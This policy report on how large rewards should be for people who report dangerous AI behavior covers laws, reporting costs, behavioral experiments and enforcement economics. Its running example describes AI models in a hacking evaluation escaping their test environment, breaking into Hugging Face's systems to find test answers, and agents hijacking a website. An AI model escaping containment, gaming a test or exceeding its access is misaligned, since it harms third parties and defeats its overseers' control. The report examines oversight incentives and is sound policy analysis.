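# How large should rewards be for reporting dangerous AI behavior and safety violations?

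## What can be reported about an AI system, and who gets paid for it today?

A whistleblower reward is a payment to someone who reports wrongdoing or a hidden hazard that an authority would have trouble finding. The United States has offered such payments since the Civil War, when Congress promised private citizens a share of whatever the government recovered from suppliers who cheated it. Federal agencies now pay for tips about securities fraud and tax evasion, and many software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws in their products. The question of whether to pay for reports about dangerous AI models, and how much, is newer. The people who build these models often see a danger before anyone else, and they can lose their jobs for reporting it. A reward that is too small will not persuade them to report, while one that is too large may bring in false alarms or waste money on reports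 that would have come anyway.

"Informant" here means anyone, inside or outside a company, who reports misconduct or a hazard. "Whistleblower" is the usual word for an insider, and most laws use it.

This report uses one example throughout, a real incident with a hypothetical addition. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models broke out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion on its own servers and announced it before OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) adds a hypothetical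 employee who saw the risk beforehand and told a government body. This is plausible because OpenAI conceded in its later technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Three kinds of report

What the employee can put in the report depends on what the law requires and what the company has promised.

The simplest thing to report is that a developer broke a law or a safety commitment it had published. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sorts the laws' requirements into transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a document that explains how a developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks, and California can fine a developer that departs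 from its own framework. If OpenAI's framework had ruled out any path from a hacking test to the internet, and the employee knew of one, the employee could quote that commitment and identify the path in the report.

An auditor, as well as an informant, might find a breach of that sort. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to a guide to these laws by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe.

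The remaining category is dangerous behavior that breaks no law. In this case, the employee has watched a model probe the limits of its test environment and expects a stronger version to get past them. The staff have followed every procedure, and the company has made no promise that the employee could cite. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. New laws can turn such a danger into a reportable violation. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed to add language on containment to a federal AI bill after the Hugging Face incident. If a containment rule were in force, the employee's warning about the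 test environment might count as reporting a violation.

The employee may instead know about a capability that the developer has not disclosed. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives a hypothetical case. A routine internal evaluation finds that a new model, with a little prompting to get past its safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to get around, and publicly misstates the test results. Bullock and Arnold, both lawyers, think it "highly uncertain" that any of this is illegal. In the escape example, the undisclosed capability would be an internal prototype's ability to find and use previously unknown software flaws, which matters even if the prototype never leaves its test environment. Outsiders had little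 chance of learning about it, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

There is some evidence that developers withhold this kind of information. In September 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and that people at the company had known for weeks without disclosing it. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained in a letter to the Senate that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. A House bill from June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026). If it passed, failing to report such a capability would itself be a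 violation.

A single memo from the employee could report a breach, a danger and an undisclosed capability. The distinction matters for rewards because only the breach can lead to a fine, and most existing rewards are paid from fines or damages.

### Four ways to pay an informant

In a qui tam suit, a private person, the relator, sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of what the government recovers. The main American law allowing these suits is the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government. The employee in the escape example could use it only if OpenAI had defrauded the government, for example by selling a model to a federal agency with a false assurance about containment.

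Regulators also pay cash for information. The best-known program is run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. It pays for original information that leads to a large enough penalty. Original information means facts or analysis that the SEC did not already have and that come from the informant's own knowledge or work. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people between 2012 and mid-2025. Employees of AI companies can sometimes use this program. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's center for technology policy (CITP), points to cases where a company breaks securities law in marketing its technology or courting investors. These cases are about misleading investors, so the program does not cover a dangerous situation, such as a model about to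 escape, unless securities law was also broken.

A bug bounty is a standing offer by a company to pay outsiders who find and privately report faults in its systems. The company decides which faults qualify and how much to pay for them, and its staff are usually not eligible. Several AI developers run bounties. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has published a proposal for Congress to set up bounties for AI safety faults through a federal office.

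Discretionary awards have no fixed formula. An official or a foundation decides after the fact whether a report deserves money and how much, as the State Department does when it pays for information about terrorists. Unlike awards from the fine-based schemes, a discretionary award could go to someone who reported a danger that involved no violation of the law. But an employee deciding whether to speak cannot count on receiving one.

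### What AI law offers informants as of December 2026

Laws and bills written for AI offer informants protection from retaliation but, as far as the public record shows, no money.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main statute. It bars a frontier developer from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a danger that reaches the law's "catastrophic" level. Sayidali and colleagues put that level at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The statute now covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes an engineer who runs hacking evaluations but not a colleague on the product team who noticed the same thing.

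The threshold fits the escape example badly. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited, and added that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. An employee who foresaw exactly what happened would not have foreseen anything close to a catastrophe. To claim protection for reporting the danger, that employee would have to argue from what the model might have done elsewhere.

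The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fix this. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, and they would not need to show that anyone broke a law. A worker whose employer retaliates could complain to the Department of Labor, go to federal court if the department does not act, and win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill has not moved much. In April 2026, congress.wiki's page on the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an unofficial tracker, still listed its last progress as May 15, 2025, the day it was introduced. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for federal protections after the Hugging Face attack. In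 June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues judged in August that this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. It is unclear whether the amendment has survived.

Neither version would pay informants anything beyond compensation for retaliation. Princeton CITP suggests this is because Congress typically creates monetary awards when it passes standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. AIWI, a non-profit founded by Koch that supports employees at AI companies, points out that the bill makes companies compensate mistreated whistleblowers but sets no civil penalty for the violation itself. An award therefore could not be paid as a share of a fine.

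The broader AI bills of 2026 could have changed this, but apparently have not. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June, would have barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its successor in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined catastrophic risk using the same thresholds as California, 50 casualties and $1 billion. It seems to have dropped the whistleblower provisions, which a commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, had rated the best-thought-out part of the earlier draft.

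Three bills were under discussion at the start of December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three and mentions no payment to informants under any of them. Neither does the sponsors' statement on the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Both sources are summaries, and the drafts are still changing, so the full texts could include a reward clause. The SAFE AI Act would introduce civil penalties, and a later amendment could give informants a share of them. The closest proposal in Congress is the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people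 who report AI chip smuggling but does not cover how models behave.

### Three measures of size

If a legislature decided to pay the employee, it would need a rule for the amount. A penalty-linked reward is a share of the fine or damages that the authority collects because of the report. A harm-based reward depends on the estimated loss that the report prevented. An information-based reward depends on how much decision-makers learn from the report, whether or not anyone pays a fine.

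Suppose, to use invented figures, that breaking a safety framework carries a $1 million fine and the informant's share is 25 percent. A penalty-linked reward would then be $250,000 if the fine is imposed and nothing otherwise.

For the harm-based reward, if the escape would cost $5 million to clean up and the employee's warning cuts the chance of it from 50 percent to 10 percent, the expected loss averted is 0.4 × $5 million, or $2 million. A reward of 10 percent comes to $200,000. If there is also one chance in 200 that an escaped model reaches something like a power grid and does a further $2 billion of damage, the expected cost of an escape rises by $10 million, to $15 million. The expected loss averted then rises to $6 million and the reward to $600,000, but the one-in-200 chance behind this increase is a guess that nobody can check.

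The value of the information is harder to estimate in dollars, because it depends on what the authority already knew and what it can do with the report. OpenAI published its early findings partly to help others judge what current models can do, so news of the escape was useful well beyond the two companies involved.

| What the employee does | Penalty-linked reward | Harm-based reward | Information-based reward |
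|---|---|---|---|
| Warns before the test, and the company repairs the environment | $0, since there is no fine | $200,000, or $600,000 with the small chance of disaster | High, unless the authority already had the same warning |
| Warns before the test, but the company carries on and the model escapes | $250,000 if the escape broke a rule, otherwise $0 | $0, since the escape happened anyway | High, since other developers can check their own test environments |
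| Comes forward after the company has announced the escape, with proof that it broke its framework | $250,000 | $0 for this escape | Modest: the breach is news, the escape is not |

A penalty-linked reward pays nothing in the first case, where the employee does the most good, and the full amount in the last, where the damage is already done. A harm-based reward pays more in the first case than in the last, but someone has to estimate in dollars the harm that the prevented escape would have caused. It also pays nothing to the employee whose company ignored the warning, even though the warning was correct and came in time.

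## What does reporting cost an AI employee, and what reward would cover it?

In the invented case above, the employee's reward would be between $0 and $600,000. An engineer at a leading AI company could lose several times that maximum by reporting.

### The decision to report

A simple inequality describes the choice. The employee reports if

chance of payment × discounted reward + moral satisfaction > personal cost of reporting

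or, in symbols, pR / (1 + r)^t + M > C.

R is the promised reward and p is the chance of getting it. Dividing by (1 + r)^t discounts the reward for a wait of t years at a yearly rate of r, because money that arrives later is worth less. C is what the employee loses by reporting, which is pay, equity, career prospects and friendships, plus legal bills. M is the amount of money the employee would give up for the satisfaction of having done the right thing.

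The reporting threshold is the smallest R at which the person would report. Rearranging the inequality gives a threshold of (C − M) × (1 + r)^t / p. If M is larger than C, the threshold is zero and the person reports without any reward.

Suppose an employee would lose $2 million by reporting, has a 20 percent chance of receiving a reward, would wait four years for it and discounts at 5 percent a year. If we ignore moral satisfaction for now, the one-in-five chance means the reward has to be five times the loss, or $10 million. Four years of discounting multiplies that by about 1.216, which raises the threshold to about $12.2 million. If the reward were 25 percent of the company's penalty, the penalty would have to be almost $49 million.

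| Change to the starting case | Reporting threshold |
|---|---|
| None | $12.2 million |
| Payment comes after one year | $10.5 million |
| The chance of payment is 50 percent | $4.9 million |
| The chance of payment is 80 percent | $3.0 million |
| 80 percent chance, payment after one year | $2.6 million |
| The law protects the equity, so the loss is only $500,000 | $3.0 million |
| The employee values the moral satisfaction at $500,000 | $9.1 million |
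| The employee discounts at 15 percent a year | $17.5 million |

The best way to reduce the reward needed is to make payment more certain. An agency that raised the chance of payment from 20 to 80 percent could attract the same person with a quarter of the money. Paying sooner reduces the reward much less at a 5 percent discount rate, but it matters more to someone who has lost a salary and is borrowing to pay the rent. At a 15 percent rate, cutting the wait from four years to one lowers the reward needed from $17.5 million to $11.5 million.

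The formula probably understates the value of certainty, because it treats a 20 percent chance of $10 million as equal to a certain $2 million. Most people would prefer the certain $2 million. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Suppose someone has $2 million in savings and $3 million in future earnings, and would lose $1.7 million by reporting. Under that assumption, and ignoring the wait for payment, this person would need a reward of about $23 million if the chance of payment were 20 percent, compared with $8.5 million under the simple formula. At an 80 percent chance, the two answers are almost the same, $2.2 million and $2.1 million.

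The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, according to figures cited in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Most tips are no use to the agency, and awards usually go to people who came forward years earlier, so an engineer with documents should have much better odds than one in 530. But when no fine is possible, the probability of payment, p, is zero for a reward tied to the penalty, so no promised share is large enough.

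### What an AI employee can lose

The $2 million in the example is close to what one OpenAI employee risked. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at the company for two years and resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign an agreement never to disparage OpenAI, and under the company's exit terms he could lose his vested equity (shares he had already earned) for refusing. The equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million.

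Kokotajlo seems to have kept his vested equity. On May 17, the news site Vox published an investigation of OpenAI's exit agreements, and the company contacted him within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. But the inequality uses the cost a person expects when deciding, and Kokotajlo could not have known that the press would take up his case.

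Kokotajlo's case is an imperfect guide to what reporting costs an employee. He had already resigned, so his salary was no longer at stake, and he was not reporting a particular hazard. He wanted to remain free to criticize the company later and wrote that he was not yet sure what he would want to say. Someone who gave a regulator evidence that led to a penalty could expect a harsher response.

It also shows that some people, though perhaps not many, have a reporting threshold at or near zero. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements with OpenAI, and quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. Most signers presumably had nothing they wanted to report, so these figures don't show how many people would report a danger unpaid.

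A private company can hurt employees who own its shares without canceling any of them. The stock has no public market, so employees often have to wait to sell until the company holds a tender offer, a sale that it arranges and controls. The company could leave a whistleblower out of the next one. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the pending federal bills would treat taking back equity as retaliation, and a court might find the value of private shares too speculative to compensate. They propose adding one sentence to settle the matter. In the worked example, protecting the equity lowers the threshold by about $9 million, so adding that sentence would cost far less than offering a larger reward.

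Non-disclosure agreements add a legal risk that is hard for an employee to judge. A March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, which Sayidali and colleagues cite, found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The AI bills would make the agreements unenforceable against someone who has already reported. The SEC's approach does more for employees who are still deciding whether to report, because it treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself. One penalty reached $18 million.

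An employee will also look at what happened to others who spoke up. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues cannot tell who is right, so those colleagues have to guess how the company would treat them if they spoke up.

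Reporting may also make it harder to find the next job. Beri and Baker describe AI as a tight-knit industry in which a whistleblower may face severe social consequences. The later careers of the people who signed the June 2024 open letter are more encouraging. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, a rival developer. But these are well-known safety researchers who publicly asked for better policies, and no company paid a fine because of them. Six of the 13 signatories, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, stayed anonymous.

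Senior staff may have more than $2 million to lose. Altman has said that Meta offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The reward needed rises in proportion to the loss, so under the example's assumptions, a researcher with $20 million at stake would need about $122 million.

### What it has cost people in other industries

The largest study of what happens to whistleblowers found less harm. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared up to 1,168 employees who had filed suits under the False Claims Act with people of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same companies. The whistleblowers' yearly income was about $5,500 to $6,500 lower for as long as ten years afterward, but the study found no increase in divorces or bankruptcies. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more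 than 20 years of the lost income.

The income figures are rough because Dey and colleagues used the median income of each whistleblower's neighborhood. Someone who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would show no loss. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that rank-and-file employees bore most of the cost, while middle and senior managers appeared to lose little. Well-paid AI engineers might likewise find new jobs easily. But the study's income comparison leaves out forfeited shares, and $140,000 is only 7 percent of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

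Relators in one concentrated industry fared much worse by their own account. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with 26 of the 42 relators identified in 17 cases against drug makers. Of the 22 who had worked for the accused company, 18 reported pressure or retaliation, at least eight described the financial consequences as devastating, and only two still worked in the industry afterward. Thirteen of the 26 had stress-related health problems. Their cases took 4.9 years on average, so the four-year wait in the worked example is slightly optimistic.

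All 26 whistleblowers received money, with a median of $3 million after taxes and legal fees. Most of them still thought the payoff had not been worth the personal toll, and one said he "should have taken the bribe." Kesselheim and colleagues looked only at cases that the Justice Department took up and that ended in a recovery, so their sample included only successful whistleblowers. If a median of $3 million left most of these people feeling undercompensated, an AI employee with a similar amount in equity alone would probably want more.

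Neither group worked in AI. Ethan Beri, at Oxford, and Mauricio Baker, at the research organization RAND, made the most direct attempt to draw lessons for an AI reward program, though most of the whistleblowers they studied didn't work in AI either. They chose 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, Wikipedia's and one from the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours on a case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

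Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The lower figure includes only confirmed cases, and the upper figure adds those where information was missing. Companies and agencies unjustly fired 20 to 30 percent of them, and four people received death threats. Reporting hurt the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent.

The lists include only famous people whose reports got through. They leave out people whose reports were ignored and people who saw something and kept quiet, although Beri did look at what is known about colleagues who stayed silent. Selecting for fame probably distorts some of the numbers. For instance, only four of the 30 sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker explain partly by noting that anonymous informants rarely become famous. Retaliation is also more newsworthy than its absence, so the true rate of retaliation could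 be lower than in these lists. However, in the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, only 21 percent of cases involved no retaliation, according to the whistleblowers.

### Why people report anyway

Of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, at least 26 (87 percent) appeared to have a moral motive, and the other four cases were unclear. Money was a motive for eight (27 percent), but it might have been the sole motive only for Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud. At least a third of the whistleblowers seem to have had a grudge.

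The drug-company relators gave similar reasons. All of them told Kesselheim and colleagues that the prospect of a reward had not motivated them, and only six had set out to file a qui tam suit. They cited integrity, justice, public safety and the fear of being blamed themselves. The researchers acknowledge that some of this may be what people like to tell an interviewer. One relator said the danger had made the difference, and that she might not have been so brave if the product had been something like a diaper-rash cream. If she is typical, M grows with the harm at stake, and a model that could do serious damage would prompt more unpaid reports than a billing fraud would.

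Beri and Baker's sample doesn't show that money hardly matters, because only four of the 30 people in it reported through a channel that could have paid them. When R is zero, the inequality holds only for people whose moral satisfaction exceeds their cost, so a sample of people who reported unpaid will look highly moral. The people a reward might have persuaded stayed silent, so they don't appear on a list of notable whistleblowers.

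Beri and Baker make a similar point and argue for generous payment. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions the agencies collect. Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers should get a larger percentage unless the sanctions are big enough to provide the extra incentive, though in their summary they say more cautiously that the share could be similar to existing programs. They rely on a model by the economist Yehonatan Givati, in which the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain and with how much the whistleblower personally stands to lose. They expect both to be unusually high in AI.

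The 30 histories don't compare larger and smaller rewards, so the case for going above 30 percent rests on theory and on AI salaries. Beri and Baker also say the reward must stay below the sanction, since otherwise a company and an informant could break the rule together, pay the fine out of the reward and split the rest. With a $1 million fine, the reward would cover less than half of a $2 million loss. Raising the percentage cannot close that gap, so they recommend sanctions high enough to offset what a company gains by breaking the law.

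### Does money displace conscience?

If most people report for moral reasons, paying them might weaken that motivation, an effect psychologists call motivation crowding. In the inequality, M would shrink when R is introduced, so a reward would add less than its face value and could even reduce reporting.

*The Economic and Behavioral Effects of Offering Financial Rewards for Internal Whistle-Blowing* (Stikeleather, 2013) tested for crowding out in a laboratory labor market. Employers hired workers and sometimes lost money to a theft that only the worker could see. One group of employers could offer a reward for reporting it, while the other could only pay good wages and hope for loyalty. The option to offer rewards reduced workers' non-financial motivation to report, but employers who had it still received more reports and earned more.

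In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran a larger experiment with 471 participants at a Californian university. Each "firm" had a manager and two employees. The manager could break the law to increase the firm's earnings, at the expense of six other participants who played the public. Employees shared in the gain and said in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee the equivalent of $2.50 and the manager $7. In half of the conditions, an employee who reported also received $5.

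The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's lawbreaking cost them money, and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| Public knew of its loss | Public could judge the whistleblower | Would report, no reward | Would report, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

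Rewards roughly tripled or quadrupled reporting in three of the four situations but had no effect in the fourth, where the victims knew about the harm but had no way to respond to the whistleblower. Butler and colleagues had not expected the exception and could only speculate about the reason. Perhaps visible harm had already engaged people's consciences, and the money interfered with that motive. The percentages imply only 20 to 34 employees in each experimental group, so the result could also be partly chance. If it is real, rewards may do little to encourage confidential reports about AI dangers that the public already fears, because those reports closely resemble the situation in which money had no effect.

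The reward in this experiment was twice the cost of reporting, and participants did not have to wait years for it. The results therefore support ample, prompt rewards but provide little evidence about rewards that are small compared with the loss or unlikely to be paid. Modest sums can work when the stakes are also modest. *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) found in another laboratory experiment that rewards, fines for staying silent and even a simple instruction to report all increased reporting. An instruction costs almost nothing, which is one reason to compare rewards with other tools. *The incentives matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) used surveys to compare rewards, legal duties, liabilities and protections.

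The most worrying evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Afghanistan. For *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2021) used a confidential phone survey to ask 2,040 employees in 151 schools which colleagues had been absent from work. He offered some of them money for each absent colleague they named. He also told some that the education ministry might see the answers and punish the absentees, and promised others that it would not.

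When colleagues might suffer, 15 percent of the employees named someone when offered no reward, and only 10 percent did so for money. When no one would suffer, payment raised reporting from 6 to 12 percent. Because the same sums increased reporting when no one would suffer, Fiorin rules out the explanation that they were too small. In a later survey, 42 percent of employees thought unpaid reporting was wrong, and 69 percent objected to reporting for a reward. The rewards reduced reporting only in schools where a majority objected to them.

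How far this carries over to an AI company depends on whether employees see a report as harming the company or harming their friends. A report about a dangerous model will often implicate a particular team, and if it lowers the company's valuation, every colleague who owns shares loses money too. But the Afghan employees risked far less than $2 million, and reporting an absent teacher does not prevent a catastrophe. Dey and colleagues saw no such reversal in the United States, where relators filed more suits after appeals courts made suing more lucrative.

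According to Beri and Baker, the economist Niklas Wallmeier reviewed the experiments in 2023 and concluded that rewards make people more likely to report, but that the evidence conflicts on whether payment crowds out moral motives. *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* provides some evidence that the two can coexist. In its survey, which used short hypothetical cases, people who cared more about others responded to payment for external reports and remained willing to raise problems inside their company.

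### When a small reward is worse than none

A reward does harm when it weakens an employee's moral motive to report and is too small to make up for the loss. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million by reporting but values the moral satisfaction at $2.2 million, and so would report without a reward. If the offer of a bounty makes the report feel like a sale and lowers that satisfaction to $1.7 million, the employee is now $300,000 short. With a 20 percent chance of payment and a four-year wait, the reward would have to be $1.8 million to close that gap. Any smaller offer, including the $250,000 and $600,000 rewards from the escape example, would lose a report that the employee would have made for free.

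The $500,000 drop in satisfaction is a made-up figure, and nobody has measured the real drop at an AI company. But *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, 2017) found in an experiment that a reward program can, in certain contexts, discourage reporting more than offering no reward. Minimum thresholds could easily have this effect. For example, the tax whistleblower program pays only when at least $2 million is in dispute (ASIS, *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation*, 2018), so someone with a smaller case learns that some reports are worth money but theirs isn't.

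A small bounty is also of little use at an AI company, because it can persuade only those employees whose moral satisfaction already comes close to covering a loss in the millions, and they are the people it is most likely to offend. Better odds of payment would help here too. With an 80 percent chance of payment and a one-year wait, the employee in this example would need only about $394,000, so the $600,000 reward would be enough.

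## What do models of optimal enforcement say about the size of a reward?

The reporting threshold is what it costs to get one employee to report. Whether society should pay that much depends on how the company responds, which the economic theory of law enforcement takes into account. A company that expects someone to report it may decide not to break the law, so the promise of a reward can prevent violations even if no one collects the reward.

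### Detection and punishment

The theory starts with economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats a would-be offender as someone who compares the gain from an offense with the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose a developer could save $400,000 by not isolating its test environment properly, and the fine is $1 million. Breaking the rule is profitable unless the chance of detection is above 40 percent. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the expected fine is only $100,000 and the developer skips the work. If a reward brought in enough informants to raise the chance to 45 percent, the developer would do the work.

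A fine of more than $4 million would also work, and in Becker's framework it is the cheaper remedy. Amherst College's *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment* sets out the three costs he wanted to minimize: the damage from offenses, the cost of catching offenders and the social cost of punishing them. Catching people uses up salaries and court time, but a fine only moves money from one party to another, so its social cost is close to zero. The state should therefore set fines as high as offenders can pay and spend less on detection. Rewards become useful when the fine cannot go higher, either because the offender has no more money or because the law caps it.

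### Why not pay the informant the whole fine?

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed handing enforcement to private firms and individuals. Whoever first caught and convicted an offender would keep the entire fine, and an enforcer who lost in court would pay the defendant's legal costs. Part of the appeal was that an enforcer who would receive the whole fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe.

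Landes and Posner's *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974) points out that England relied on private enforcers for much of its criminal law for centuries, with the Crown and the enforcer splitting the fines, and gradually gave up the practice in the nineteenth century. The paper argues that private enforcement would produce too much enforcement. Under Becker's logic, the state sets a high fine so that it can spend less on detection. But a private enforcer who keeps the fine will spend more on detection when the fine rises, because each offender is worth more to catch.

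Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, showed that private enforcement can detect too many offenses or too few. His model includes offenses that are worth allowing, such as double-parking outside a hospital in an emergency. In a numerical version, the gain from an offense is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The fine is 100, the most anyone can pay. Catching every offender would cost 25 per member of the population, and catching half would cost half as much. The best chance of detection, as a percentage, is the harm from one offense minus 25, up to a maximum of 100. Competing private enforcers settle at 75 percent whatever the harm, because their income depends on the fine.

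| Harm from one offense | Best chance of detection | Chance under private enforcement | People who offend under the best policy | People who offend under private enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 45% | 75% | 55% | 25% |
| 110 | 85% | 75% | 15% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 75% | 0% | 25% |

When an offense does 70 of harm, private enforcers enforce too much. With a 75 percent chance of detection, the last person deterred would have gained about 75, so stopping them makes society slightly worse off even before counting the cost of catching offenders. At 45 percent, the last person deterred would have gained 45, so preventing that offense is worth 25, which equals the cost of the extra monitoring.

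When the harm is large, private firms enforce too little. At a harm of 110, the best policy costs 21.25 per person but brings in only 12.75 in fines, because so few people still offend. No private firm would take on that loss. At a harm of 1,000, the best policy deters everyone and collects no fines, while private enforcement leaves a quarter of the population offending.

Paying enforcers a bounty that differs from the fine can fix this if they compete. The bounty that just covers their costs is 25 divided by the fraction of people who still offend, which is about 45 at a harm of 70 and 167 at a harm of 110. The right payment could therefore be less than half of the fine or well above it, and it rises without limit as offenses become rare. This does not work with a single enforcer, which would never raise detection above 50 percent, however large the bounty, because catching more offenders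 would deter the people it is paid to catch. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* extends this argument about enforcers who anticipate losing revenue.

In Polinsky's model, firms hunt for violations as a business, whereas an engineer who comes across a hole in a test environment has put almost no effort into finding it. The worry about wasted effort therefore applies mostly to outsiders who go looking for faults. Fines and rewards still serve different purposes when the informant is an insider. Legislators set a fine to deter companies, and there is no reason why that amount, or any fixed fraction of it, should also be the right amount to pay an informant.

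### Personal cost and false reports

These models leave out what an informant loses by reporting, and they assume that the accused is guilty. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) focuses on the informant's losses and the possibility that the accused is innocent. Beri and Baker base their case for paying AI whistleblowers generously on Givati's model.

Givati's model has one employer, who decides whether to break the law, and one employee, who decides whether to report it for a reward. Reporting harms the employee. The employee can also report a violation that never happened, and such a report sometimes succeeds because someone who works for the accused is well placed to make it look convincing. Givati treats the reward as a transfer, like a fine, so a large payment is not a loss to society. The losses come from violations, false reports and the harm to employees who report.

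A small formula, simpler than a full model, shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose that employees' personal costs range evenly from zero to some maximum, and that an employee reports whenever the reward multiplied by the chance of getting it is larger than the cost. The smallest reward that deters the company is then

reward = (company's gain ÷ fine) × highest personal cost ÷ (p² − q²)

where p is the chance that a true report succeeds and q is the chance that a false one does. The probabilities are squared because each of them matters twice. A better chance of success persuades more employees to report, and then more of their reports lead to a fine. False reports enter with a minus sign because a company that may have to pay a fine even when it behaves has less reason to behave.

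In the starting case below, the company saves $400,000 by breaking the rule, and the fine is $1 million. True reports succeed 80 percent of the time and false ones 10 percent. Personal costs run up to $4 million and average $2 million, which is what an AI employee might plausibly lose. The formula leaves out moral satisfaction and the wait for payment.

| Change to the starting case | Smallest reward that deters |
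|---|---|
| None | $2.54 million |
| Personal costs run only to $2 million | $1.27 million |
| The company saves only $200,000 | $1.27 million |
| The fine is $4 million | $635,000 |
| True reports succeed 60 percent of the time | $4.57 million |
| False reports succeed 50 percent of the time | $4.10 million |

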